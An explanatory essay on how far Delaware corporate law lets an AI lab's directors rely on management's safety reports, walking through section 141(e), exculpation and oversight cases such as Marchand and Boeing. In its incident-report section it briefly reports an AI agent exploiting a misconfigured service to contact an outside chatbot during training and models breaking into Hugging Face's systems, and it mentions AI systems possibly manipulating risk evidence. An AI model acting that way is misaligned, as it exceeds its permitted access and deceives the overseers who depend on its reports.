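# How far an AI developer's board can legally rely on management's safety reports

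## Who reports on safety to a lab's board, and what directors owe

A board of directors holds final legal authority over a company. Shareholders usually elect the directors, who hire and fire the chief executive, set long-term strategy and supervise the people who run the business day to day. Companies that develop frontier AI models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time, also have boards. The industry calls these companies labs, and the corporate law of Delaware, where large US companies have long preferred to incorporate, governs most of the American ones. Delaware's statutes and courts therefore largely determine how far a lab's directors may rely on what its executives tell them about a model's dangers.

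Directors of a large company have to trust management to some extent, because most of them are outsiders with other careers who meet a handful of times a year and read what management sends them beforehand. According to *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide to its corporate law, directors must rely on subordinates and need to review only information material to the decision in front of them, though they should examine it critically and "not accept it blindly". Section 141(e) of the Delaware code protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and suitable experts.

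Directors of an AI lab depend on management for information more than directors of most companies do. A supermarket chain's director can visit a shop, but finding out whether an unreleased model could help someone build a weapon takes specialists with access to the model, and the executives control both. The board's knowledge of danger therefore comes mostly from safety reports, meaning any account management gives the board of a model's dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, incidents, or compliance with safety rules.

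### The reports a lab produces

Capability evaluations test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a person with basic scientific training through making a known biological weapon, or breaking into well-defended computers without human help. Staff run them before release, and the lab publishes the results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Under OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, evaluations measure proxies for a dangerous ability. The company treats the result of a single attempt to draw out an ability as a floor on what the model can do, and it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. A director who is told that a model stayed below the threshold is therefore receiving the company's judgment, which depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the ability.

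Management has final say over a system card because the company publishes it. The evaluators work for a company that earns money from a model only after releasing it, and labs commonly pay staff partly in shares. Outsiders sometimes test models too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 statement of the company's practice, provides for third-party testing of the most capable models, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The May framework is looser, providing only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input.

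A risk report covers more than a system card. It combines findings on what models can do, how they might cause harm and how well the safeguards work into a judgement of whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic published its first in 2026, assessing how far its systems posed catastrophic risk in several categories. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, the company issues one every three to six months. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and Anthropic usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then give final approval. They also decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what happens to the model, so their own release plans depend on the report they approve.

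Anthropic takes this sort of conflict seriously in its rules for outside reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company and no family or romantic tie to anyone who works there. An employee who drafts the report and holds company shares would not meet that standard. Such an employee may still write a candid draft. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, which makes slanting it risky, and many people who choose safety work at a lab care whether its models are safe. But a director cannot easily tell a candid report from an overly optimistic one.

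Anthropic expects that AI systems might come to do much of the research and analysis behind risk assessments. A board would then be relying on executives who themselves relied on the models being assessed. Anthropic recommends that, at that stage, the industry carefully consider whether the AI systems have manipulated key evidence.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system poses acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arguments, which are that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt harm. In the nuclear industry, the operator typically writes the safety case and a government regulator examines it, whereas OpenAI does the examination itself. OpenAI's *Towards safety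 cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In November the company added that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞 reported that OpenAI would halt training or withhold a release if the evidence fell short. The team arguing that its model is ready benefits directly from a favourable review, because an unfavourable one stops its work.

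Other reports cover compliance, meaning whether the lab has kept its own promises. Most large labs have published a safety framework, a corporate policy on how they identify and limit catastrophic risks. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer carries out the policy, interprets it and receives staff complaints about breaches of it, which comes close to reviewing one's own work. Anthropic has some checks on this. Staff may complain instead to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must also go to a board member. Roughly once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were sound. OpenAI relies on continuing legal and compliance reviews and an assessment of its framework at least every twelve months, and its legal department oversees changes to the text.

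Banks and insurers usually have a chief risk officer and internal auditors who can report to the board without going through the executives they check. Most labs do not promise this. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic scored 75% for having a risk executive, well above the rest. The study graded written commitments, so a company may have auditors its framework does not mention. It also predates Anthropic's current policy.

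The last type of report is the incident report, an account of something that went wrong. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model acting on its own through software tools, exploited a misconfigured network service during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI says its monitors noticed within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. Nearly everything in such a report comes from the lab's own logs and investigators. Those investigators may have helped build the system that failed, and their findings can delay the next release. But after a larger incident in July, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research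 published independent investigations.

### What reaches the directors

At OpenAI, safety decisions pass through the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. Under the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's main policy on severe risks, the group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI announced a rewrite of that policy in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). The November document keeps the same outline. The advisory group may check decisions at each stage of a model's life, and the committee supervises. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

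The *Frontier Governance Framework* names one item that must go before the committee: material changes to the framework itself. These changes also go to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for the purposes of European law. For incidents, the framework provides for alerting "appropriate internal teams" and, where the law requires, the authorities. It contains no rule about telling the board, although the more detailed response plan behind it may. If staff disagree over whether to publish an incident, the Safety Advisory Group decides. How much the committee learns about a particular model therefore depends a good deal on what the leadership passes on to it and what the committee thinks to ask for.

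How far a board can rely on safety reports also depends on whether anyone below it has a complete view of the risks. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records OpenAI's denial in an update. The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects. If the head of safety combines their findings for the board, directors depend heavily on that one summary.

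Anthropic gives its board firmer written rights. Once the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved a risk report, they must promptly send the board the report, their decision and the internal criticism of the draft. The criticism lets directors see where the company's own experts disagreed. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, receives the same papers. The board also gets quarterly updates on complaints of non-compliance, including unfounded ones. It must be told promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk, and it must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy.

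The directors normally see a risk report after the executives have approved it. Their approval is necessary only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a lab's models add little danger because rival models already pose much of the same danger. Anthropic has committed to an outside review when the trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model that can automate AI research to a high degree and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge it. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so directors may have to form a view before they can read an independent one. Anthropic has said it will try to have the outside review come first.

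At both labs, executives ordinarily make the decisions and directors oversee them. Corporate law permits this arrangement, so the legal risk for directors comes from how they carry out their oversight.

### The duties and the shields

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves adequately and pay attention when they make decisions. If a lab's directors approved a model's release after ten minutes' discussion, without opening the risk report in their board papers, a court would consider how much time they had, what they read, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice. It would find a breach only if they had been grossly negligent, which means they had departed drastically from how a careful director behaves.

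Directors who prepare properly are protected by the business judgment rule, which presumes that they decided in good faith and on adequate information. If a board reads the safety report, questions the people who wrote it and then approves the model's release, a court will not judge whether the approval was wise, even if a criminal later uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The presumption can fail if most of the directors had a conflicting interest in the decision.

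The duty of loyalty requires directors to act in good faith for the company rather than for other interests. A director who steers a computing contract to a firm that the director secretly owns breaches this duty, as does a board that has the company break the law because doing so is profitable. The duty also requires directors to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the rules that apply to it, and to monitor whether senior managers follow them. Delaware lawyers call this oversight duty the Caremark duty, after the case that established it.

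Directors act in bad faith when they knowingly disregard their duties or knowingly cause the company to break the law. For example, a lab's directors would be acting in bad faith if they learned that the lab had broken state law by not reporting a serious incident to the California authorities, and kept quiet to protect a launch date. If they missed the same lapse because none of them read the appendix that mentioned it, they would be careless, and Delaware law treats carelessness far more leniently.

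Shareholders enforce these duties mainly through derivative suits. When directors' misconduct costs a company money, the claim belongs to the company, and the board would normally decide whether to bring it. Because boards rarely sue their own members, the law lets a shareholder sue on the company's behalf, with any damages going to the company. If a lab paid $500 million to settle claims over an incident, a shareholder might sue the directors to recover that sum for the lab.

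Exculpation is the directors' strongest protection. Section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware code lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care. Under such a charter, the directors who spent ten minutes on the release would owe no damages, even if a court found them grossly negligent. *The Delaware Way* explains that without this protection, fear of liability would discourage directors from taking sensible risks that benefit shareholders.

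### Why bad faith usually decides whether directors pay

If a company has an exculpation clause, a shareholder who wants damages from directors over a safety failure must show something worse than carelessness. Except in cases of self-dealing, that generally means bad faith. The clause cannot cover bad faith because acting in bad faith breaches the duty of loyalty.

A charter provision that excuses directors from damages for carelessness can protect them well before trial. A shareholder who brings a derivative suit must either ask the board to sue or set out specific facts showing that the request would be futile, for instance because at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of personal liability. Directors covered by the provision face no such likelihood on a claim of carelessness, as the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2021 in a suit involving Facebook's board. If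 a suit alleges only careless oversight, a court can therefore dismiss it before the shareholder can demand internal emails or question directors under oath.

Suppose the safety report behind the release in the $500 million settlement example had badly understated the danger. If the directors skimmed the report and believed it, they were perhaps negligent, but the clause protects them. If the evaluators had warned the directors that the tests were unreliable, and the directors approved the release knowing that they were neglecting their duty to find out more, the clause does not protect them. The company loses the same amount in both cases, but the directors' protection depends on their state of mind, which a court has to infer from the information they received and what they did about it.

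Safety reports therefore matter legally as well as practically. A candid warning exposes directors to liability if they do nothing about it, while a reassuring report tends to protect them even if it turns out to be wrong. Delaware's oversight duty limits the protection directors get from not knowing about a problem. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post on how that duty applies to self-improving AI, points out that directors with an exculpation clause can still be liable for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight. The shareholder must still allege that the failure was knowing.

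How courts would apply these rules to a lab is uncertain. As of 14 May 2026, no Delaware court had yet decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The Stanford post likewise found that no court had placed AI safety among the risks so central to a business that the board must have its own means of hearing about them. Any answer for labs therefore has to draw on cases from other industries: contaminated ice cream in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a drug company's compliance with clinical trial rules in *Clovis Oncology* (2019), aircraft safety in *Boeing* (2021), and a bank's failure to report suspicious transactions in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). All of those companies worked under regulators with detailed, long-established rules. Labs have far fewer such rules to follow,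 so lawyers can reasonably disagree about how much of the reasoning applies to them.

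## When directors may rely on what officers tell them

If a lab releases a model relying on a safety report that proves wrong, section 141(e) is one of the directors' main defences. It sets out whose reports directors may rely on and under what conditions. Delaware's legislature passed the original version in 1943.

### What the statute covers

Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* protects only members of the board and its committees, "in the performance of such member's duties". A chief executive who also sits on the board can use it to defend a vote as a director, but not an executive decision. Section 141(j) applies the same rule to the governing bodies of corporations without shareholders, including Delaware nonprofits such as the OpenAI Foundation, unless their charters provide otherwise.

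Directors may rely on the company's records and on "information, opinions, reports or statements" that officers, employees, board committees or "any other person" present to the company. These would include a system card, an incident log, a spoken briefing from the head of biosecurity testing, and a safety committee's report to the full board.

The director must rely "in good faith". The law firm Simpson Thacher points out that Delaware's corporation statute does not define the phrase, so judges have had to define it. They look at what the director actually knew and intended. A director who knows that the testers used the wrong version of a model cannot rely in good faith on their results.

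A director who meets the conditions "shall" be "fully protected". The Delaware Supreme Court has read those words to mean freedom from liability, which is narrower than the phrase "fully protected" suggests.

### In-house staff and outside evaluators

The statute ends with two conditions. The director must reasonably believe that the subject falls within "such other person's professional or expert competence", and someone acting for the company must have selected that person with reasonable care. The words "such other person" refer back to "any other person", so on the natural reading both conditions apply only to outsiders.

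The statute's history supports that reading. *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* (Uebler, 2010) traces the wording back to 1943, when directors could rely on reports from the company's own officials, an independent accountant, or an appraiser whom the board had selected with reasonable care. The requirement of careful selection applied to the appraiser, not the officials. In 1987 the legislature replaced the accountant and the appraiser with any suitable expert, so an AI evaluation firm can now qualify.

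On paper, therefore, a board that relies on an outside evaluator must be able to show that the evaluator was expert and carefully chosen, while a board that relies on the lab's own biosecurity team need not show either.

The extra burden is light. In *Selectica v. Versata* (2010), the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court, accepted a board's reliance on a tax adviser because he had worked as a tax lawyer and accountant and had done dozens of similar studies. A board could defend its reliance on an evaluator with a long record of testing frontier models on similar grounds. But competence in one field does not carry over to another, and Delaware judges have doubted that lawyers can vouch for the financial fairness of a deal. By the same logic, a firm that specialises in breaking into software would be a poor authority on whether a model could help someone make a virus. A board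 may not be able to rely at all on a favourable test by researchers the lab never engaged, because nobody selected them on the company's behalf.

Directors cannot rely on everything an officer tells them. In *Union Illinois v. Korte* (2001), directors accepted a share price of $15 from an officer whose only supporting figures did not reflect what the shares were worth. The Court of Chancery refused them the protection of section 141(e). The same court had earlier held that this protection applies only if the board acted reasonably as well as in good faith. Directors who knew that a marketing manager had run the biosecurity tests would struggle to meet that standard, even though the manager was an employee.

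### How much questioning the courts expect

In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers Mfg. Co.* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court explained how far directors may trust subordinates. Allis-Chalmers made electrical equipment, employed more than 31,000 people and let department managers set most prices. From 1956 some of its employees conspired with competitors to fix prices and rig bids, and the company pleaded guilty to federal antitrust charges. Shareholders sued the directors but had no evidence that any director had known about the scheme. They argued that the board should have had a system for catching such misconduct, and that two 1937 regulatory orders against price-fixing should have alerted it to the risk.

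The court rejected both arguments. Only three directors knew about the old orders, and they had satisfied themselves that the company had never done what the orders forbade. Directors could trust their subordinates' honesty until "something occurs to put them on suspicion that something is wrong", so they did not have to run a "corporate system of espionage".

Even in 1963, the court limited this trust, saying directors would be liable if they recklessly trusted an obviously untrustworthy employee or ignored obvious signs of wrongdoing, whether on purpose or through inattention. A lab's board could not keep relying on a safety chief it had caught falsifying results. Later decisions require boards to try to set up a reporting system, which the 1963 court did not. But the court's passage on trusting subordinates has survived, and the legal database Syfert lists a July 2024 Court of Chancery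 decision that quotes it.

In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors went wrong by not questioning what they heard. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* reprints the case, which concerned the sale of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, suggested a price of $55 a share to a buyer, based on how much debt the company's cash flow could support, not on what the company was worth. Most of the directors came to the board meeting without knowing its purpose. They heard a 20-minute talk from Van Gorkom, who had not read the merger agreement, and a short statement from the finance chief, who said his studies were not a valuation. After two hours they approved the sale.

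The directors argued that they had relied on their officers. The court replied that a report must bear on the decision at hand and deserve "good faith, not blind, reliance". Van Gorkom's talk lacked substance because he did not know the main terms of the agreement he was describing. The finance chief's remarks addressed a different question. Because the directors had no documents and little time, they had a duty to question both men, and reasonable questions would have revealed the gaps. The court found the directors grossly negligent.

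A lab's board would be in a similar position if an executive summarised an evaluation report without having read it, or if the board saw only tests of an earlier version of the model, because those tests would not bear on the release it was approving.

Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as the one case in which Delaware courts made disinterested directors pay for a breach of the duty of care. The legislature responded by allowing corporations to exempt directors from such liability, which is known as exculpation. The casebook's editors think a Delaware court would be unlikely to impose liability on the same facts today, even without exculpation.

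A shareholder who wants to challenge a board's reliance on an expert must also get past the rules on pleading, which Chief Justice Veasey, in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), set out. Disney's board had hired Michael Ovitz as president in 1995 with advice from Graef Crystal, a pay consultant. Ovitz left after about 14 months with a package that the shareholders valued at more than $140 million. Crystal later said that nobody had worked out what an early departure would cost. The court presumed that the board had relied on Crystal properly, and his regrets did not rebut the presumption. To avoid dismissal, a shareholder needed to allege specific facts showing, for example, that:

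- the directors did not in fact rely on the expert;
- they did not rely in good faith;
- they did not reasonably believe that the advice was within the expert's competence;
- the company chose the expert carelessly, and the directors were to blame for that;
- the board missed something important and readily available, and so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised; or
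- the decision was so unconscionable that it amounted to waste or fraud.

The grounds about competence and selection match the statute's conditions for relying on outsiders. The other grounds make as much sense for reports from a lab's own staff as for reports from outsiders.

The Disney shareholders rewrote their complaint, and in 2003 the Court of Chancery let it proceed, as the Delaware Supreme Court recounted in its 2006 decision. The directors won at trial. The judge found that the board's pay committee had relied on Crystal in good faith because its members knew of nothing to suggest that his analysis was inaccurate or incomplete.

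Uebler notes that directors who cite their lawyers' advice as a defence may have to disclose it. Courts do not let a party cite advice and also keep it secret. A lab that has lawyers run an incident investigation to keep the findings confidential may later have to choose between that confidentiality and its directors' defence.

### What "fully protected" leaves exposed

A footnote in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Rural Metro Corporation Stockholders Litigation* (2014) distinguishes breaching a duty from having to pay damages for the breach. The directors of Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, had sold it to a private equity firm. They had already settled with the shareholders, so the remaining defendant was RBC, a bank that had advised them. To hold RBC liable for helping the directors breach their duties, the court first had to find that the directors had breached them. It asked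 whether they had acted reasonably, which is the test Delaware courts apply when directors sell a company for cash and is stricter than the business judgment rule.

In the footnote, the court observed that directors who act unreasonably on expert advice could breach their duties and yet be "fully protected" against liability. On this view, section 141(e) saves directors from paying damages but does not prevent a finding that they breached their duties. Such a finding can expose others to liability. The court held that the company's exculpation clause did not protect RBC because it covered only directors. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *RBC Capital Markets Opinion* on the appeal, the lower court set RBC's liability at about $75.8 million, or 83% of the shareholders' loss. A court may also be able to block a decision that the directors made in good faith. Uebler cites a 2010 hearing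 at which the Court of Chancery doubted that section 141(e) could protect a decision from an injunction.

Atkins (2014), in *Reliance by Directors*, objected that a director who chooses an adviser carefully and follows the advice may still face a public finding of breach. Atkins, a corporate lawyer at Skadden, proposed that courts judge the transaction separately from the directors' conduct and find another legal basis for pursuing dishonest advisers. He conceded that section 141(e) was not at issue in Rural/Metro. The directors in that case had not done everything right either, because they received information about the company's value too late to consider it properly.

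The footnote matters more when a board is selling the lab than when it is releasing a model. A release is an ordinary business decision, so the business judgment rule normally applies, and courts would seldom find that directors who relied on a competent report had breached their duties in the first place.

### Directors with a stake in the release

Section 141(e) has no exception for directors with a personal interest in a decision, but the Court of Chancery has created one. In *Valeant v. Jerney* (2007), directors of a drug company had voted themselves large cash bonuses. One of them, Adam Jerney, argued that he had relied on a report from pay consultants. The court made him return his entire $3 million bonus and pay further damages. It reasoned that if expert advice were a complete defence, hired experts would decide whether a self-interested deal was fair, which is the judge's task.

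Uebler argues that this exception is a mistake. The statute's words cover every director, and Uebler found nothing in its history suggesting a narrower purpose. Ernest Folk, who helped revise Delaware's corporation law in 1967, seems to have assumed that the section also protected directors with conflicts of interest. Exculpation and the business judgment rule already shield directors without conflicts from most claims of carelessness, so in Uebler's view the section has a real purpose only if it also protects directors who have them.

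Uebler's main example is PNB, a small Illinois bank that bought out several hundred of its shareholders. An appraiser valued the shares at $40.74, and the bank paid $41. A court later put their value at $52.34 and held the directors liable for the difference, although it found no bad faith. The directors had a conflict of interest because they were major shareholders who would keep their own shares and so gain from a low price. Uebler would make conflicted directors hand back only their personal profit if they followed the advice reasonably and honestly and the unfairness came from the advice itself.

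No Delaware court had adopted this position when Uebler wrote. Section 144 of the Delaware Code now protects directors who deal with their own company from damages if fully informed, disinterested fellow directors approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. That protection depends on the fellow directors' approval, so it does not settle whether a conflicted director may rely on an expert.

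Suppose a lab's chief executive sits on the board and votes to release a model, relying on a risk report by the executive's own staff. The wording of section 141(e) covers this reliance, because the chief executive is a board member and the staff are employees. Owning shares would not normally create a conflict, since a director usually counts as interested only when other shareholders do not share the benefit. But if the chief executive stood to receive a large personal bonus for launching on time, a court that followed *Valeant* would probably refuse the reliance defence.

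Uebler's argument would be of limited help to this chief executive because it covers only outside experts. Uebler also accepted that a director who relies on an expert may be acting in bad faith if the expert is beholden to someone with an interest in the decision. Staff whom the chief executive can dismiss are beholden in this way.

A chief executive also tends to know things that the report leaves out. One who had cut the testing short, for example, would know why the results were thin. In *Citigroup* (2009), the Court of Chancery accepted that even expert directors may rely on officers' work. But in *Emerging Communications* (2004), it held a director with financial expertise liable for approving a price that he knew, or had strong reason to believe, was unfair.

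Even if the chief executive kept the defence, it would protect only against damages under the Rural/Metro footnote, and a court could still find a breach. The chief executive could also face a claim as an officer. Section 141(e) does not cover officers, and Delaware does not let companies exculpate them in derivative suits.

### A release memo, element by element

Suppose a lab's head of evaluations concludes in a memo to the board that a new model is below the threshold for helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The seven directors read the memo, question its author for an hour, and vote to release the model with the recommended safeguards. But the memo is wrong, and a criminal uses the model in an attack. The lab pays $500 million to settle the resulting claims, and a shareholder sues the directors.

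Section 141(e) would protect the directors. They were acting in that role, and an employee had presented the memo to the company. The memo covered the model and the danger at issue in their vote. They read it, followed it, and knew of nothing that undermined it. They would not have to prove that its author was an expert or had been chosen carefully. If an outside evaluator had written it, the directors would need good reason to trust the evaluator's competence in biosecurity, and evidence that the evaluator had been chosen carefully.

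If the board had dropped one of the recommended safeguards, its position would be less certain. Uebler thinks directors should have to follow advice in all material respects before they can claim to have relied on it. The trial judge in the Disney case disagreed, because experts are there to assist a board, not replace it. Uebler would also require the harm to arise from the advice. On that view, a memo about biological weapons would be no defence if weak security at the lab had let thieves steal the model.

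If the directors never read the memo, they did not rely on it, so section 141(e) does not protect them. A director who listened to the author's briefing instead could still claim to have relied on the briefing. Each director's protection is separate, so one who read the memo would still be protected even if the others had not. Those who neither read the memo nor heard the briefing could be found grossly negligent, and their remaining defense would be exculpation. Courts presume that a board relied on its advisers properly, so the shareholder would need specific evidence that it had not, such as a log showing that nobody had opened the file.

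If the testers tell the board that they ran out of time, the directors may rely on the memo only as a partial test that found no danger. They are probably still protected if they ask what is missing and hear a convincing explanation of why the remaining tests are unlikely to change the result. If they vote without asking, they look much like the Trans Union board. The gap might also be so obvious that failing to consider it would be gross negligence under *Brehm*, whatever the testers recommended. Directors who deliberately avoided learning more would risk a finding of bad faith. If the testers had told only their manager, who then left the warning out of the memo, the directors would keep their protection and the manager would face the claim.

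A bonus that the author receives only if the model is released makes the memo less trustworthy, but it does not automatically prevent directors from relying on it. Section 141(e) does not require employees to be independent. If it did, the boards of labs that pay staff partly in shares could rely on few of their employees. Directors who did not know about the bonus, and had no reason to suspect it, would keep their protection.

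However, boards often approve senior executives' pay, so the directors may well know about the bonus. Courts are reluctant to defer to directors who relied on financial advisers whose fees depended on a deal going through. In *Rural Metro*, as Atkins notes, the court faulted the directors for failing to consider their bank's pay and conflicts. Lab directors who knew about the bonus would be much safer if someone without such a bonus checked the results. If they did nothing, a court would probably see carelessness rather than bad faith, and exculpation would protect them from damages. The report's author could be liable if the bonus had led to slanted findings.

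The last possibility is that management ran a test, saw the model fail, and hid the result from the board. The closest precedent is *Mills Acquisition v. Macmillan* (1989). Robert Maxwell and the investment firm KKR were bidding for Macmillan, a publisher. Macmillan's chief executive, who had a personal interest in KKR's success, told KKR what Maxwell had offered and did not mention the tip at the critical board meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court held that when people who stand to gain deceive a board in this way, "the protections girding the decision itself vanish".

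That ruling was about whether to block part of the deal, not whether the outside directors should pay damages. If management deceived a lab's directors and they had no reason to suspect it, they would probably still be protected from personal liability, even if a court halted the release. The executives who hid the test would face claims of disloyalty, as would a chief executive who knew about it and voted as a director. An outside evaluator that knowingly helped them could face the kind of claim that succeeded against RBC.

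The court also called Macmillan's board "torpid, if not supine". The directors had left the auction to advisers the chief executive had chosen, although they knew insiders were among the bidders. A lab's board would be open to similar criticism if it left all the testing to executives with a stake in the launch.

### What the statute adds to an exculpation clause

Most Delaware companies have an exculpation clause, which already protects directors from damages for honest but careless reliance. Section 141(e) adds little protection against damages for these directors, because a director who knew the report was false loses both protections. In a 2004 case, the Court of Chancery found that the clause alone protected the defendants and did not consider section 141(e).

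The section remains useful mostly as evidence, because proof that a director sought a competent report and followed it makes bad faith harder to show. In Caremark (1996), the court noted that experts had told the board that the company's practices were lawful but open to challenge. The section matters more at a company without a clause.

Atkins argued that if section 141(e) also prevented findings of breach, directors would question their informants more closely, because this would protect their reputations. As the law stands, an exculpated director who skims a report and honestly believes it owes no damages, and neither does one who spends an hour questioning the safety team. Reliance on an in-house report protects a director at least as well as reliance on an outside one. Section 141(e) therefore gives a lab's directors little financial reason to seek independent verification.

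## Why safety reporting cannot be left to management's choice

Section 141(e) protects directors who rely on reports they have received. If management never sends a report, the directors have nothing to rely on, and a shareholder may bring a reporting-system claim, which alleges that the directors made no good-faith effort to have a board-level system for hearing about a serious risk. Exculpation does not cover this claim, because Delaware courts treat such a failure as bad faith.

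### How the duty arose

*Caremark* (1996) created the duty. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation of its payments to doctors. Under the Allis-Chalmers decision of 1963, directors had needed no system for detecting wrongdoing until something made them suspicious. But Chancellor William Allen of the Court of Chancery wrote that a modern board should satisfy itself that the company's reporting system would bring it appropriate information "in a timely manner as a matter of ordinary operations". Strine quoted this passage in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Allen left the system's level of detail to the directors' business judgment.

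He also made liability hard to establish. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith, such as when a board had made no attempt to put a reporting system in place. He called the claim possibly the hardest in corporate law for a plaintiff to win.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) and tied it to bad faith. Directors breach the duty of loyalty if they "utterly" fail to put any reporting system in place, or if they have a system and consciously fail to monitor it. In either situation, they are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. The directors in that case won, although their bank had paid $50 million after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. An outside auditor's report showed that the board had approved compliance policies, assigned the monitoring to particular employees and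 departments, and followed their work through periodic reports. Under *Stone*, a board can therefore meet its duty through reports that employees write. The court did not decide how minimal a system could be before it would count as no system.

### What Blue Bell's managers knew

Blue Bell Creameries made little besides ice cream. In early 2015 its products spread the bacterium listeria, and three people died. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. It ran so short of cash that it accepted an investment that diluted its shareholders, one of whom, Jack Marchand, sued.

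Inspectors had been finding problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, including condensation dripping into cartons. Marchand obtained the board's minutes before suing, and his complaint set them against what management knew:

| Date | What management learned | What the board's minutes record |
|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | An outside laboratory twice reports likely listeria at the Oklahoma plant | Nothing about listeria |
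| April 2014 | More positive listeria tests, and three counts of coliform bacteria far above legal limits | A brief discussion of plant operations and "a good report" from a Texas environmental agency |
| September 2014 | Positive listeria tests keep arriving, ten over the year | An outside sanitation audit "went well" |
| Mid-February 2015 | Texas health officials find listeria in Blue Bell samples, and the company's own swabs test positive | Nothing about listeria on 19 February |
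| Late February 2015 | Blue Bell begins a limited recall | A first mention of the recall, with the response left to management |

The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in 2018. Blue Bell had a sanitation manual, an outside laboratory and an outside auditor, and its executives regularly briefed the board on operations, so the judge thought Marchand was really complaining that the monitoring had worked badly. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed. Chief Justice Strine agreed that courts should not judge the effectiveness of a monitoring system after the fact, but he found that, on the pleaded facts, there was no such system at board level.

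The board had no committee for food safety, no rule requiring management to report on it, and no regular time for discussing it. Managers had received warnings but did not pass them on, so the board heard favourable news without the reports that contradicted it. Strine called food safety "essential and mission critical" for a company with one product. He held that a board that makes no effort to stay informed about such a risk has not acted in good faith.

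The directors answered that federal and state regulators inspected the plants and gave management the results. Strine replied that routine regulatory requirements are not usually aimed at the board. Meeting them showed that management nominally followed standard rules, but it did not show that anyone had arranged for the directors to hear what the inspectors found. Management's briefings on operations did not help the directors either. Managers at every company touch on operations at board meetings, so if such briefings were enough, no board could fail the test.

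By the same reasoning, a lab could publish every document a safety statute requires and still have no board-level system if its directors learn the contents only when an executive chooses to tell them.

The 2019 ruling only allowed Marchand's case to go ahead. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Set to Face Persistent Outbreak Claims in Delaware* (2025) reported that a $60 million settlement of a related suit in 2020 did not end the case. In February 2026 it became the first oversight claim to reach trial. The former chief executive testified that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026). But another executive said that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the products, according to Bloomberg Law's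 *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). If that is right, a rule that test results must go to the board would not have been enough, because an executive could cancel the test before there was a result to report.

In closing arguments in July, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook asked whether "loose, unwritten expectations" that left reporting to management's discretion could satisfy the duty. The directors' lawyer said that food safety information had reached the board. He added that even a complete failure of oversight would not make the directors liable unless they knew they were failing in their duties. In mid-August, Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Victory, Blue Bell Trial Shape Board Oversight Duties* (2026) reported that a ruling might come later in the year. Bloomberg Law's earlier *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would very probably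 win, because bad faith is so hard to prove.

### What Boeing's chief executive told the board

Boeing's directors heard about aircraft safety when their chief executive chose to write to them. In *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, Zurn (2021) took the facts from the shareholders' complaint and the company documents behind it, and had to draw reasonable inferences in the shareholders' favour. No trial tested the facts.

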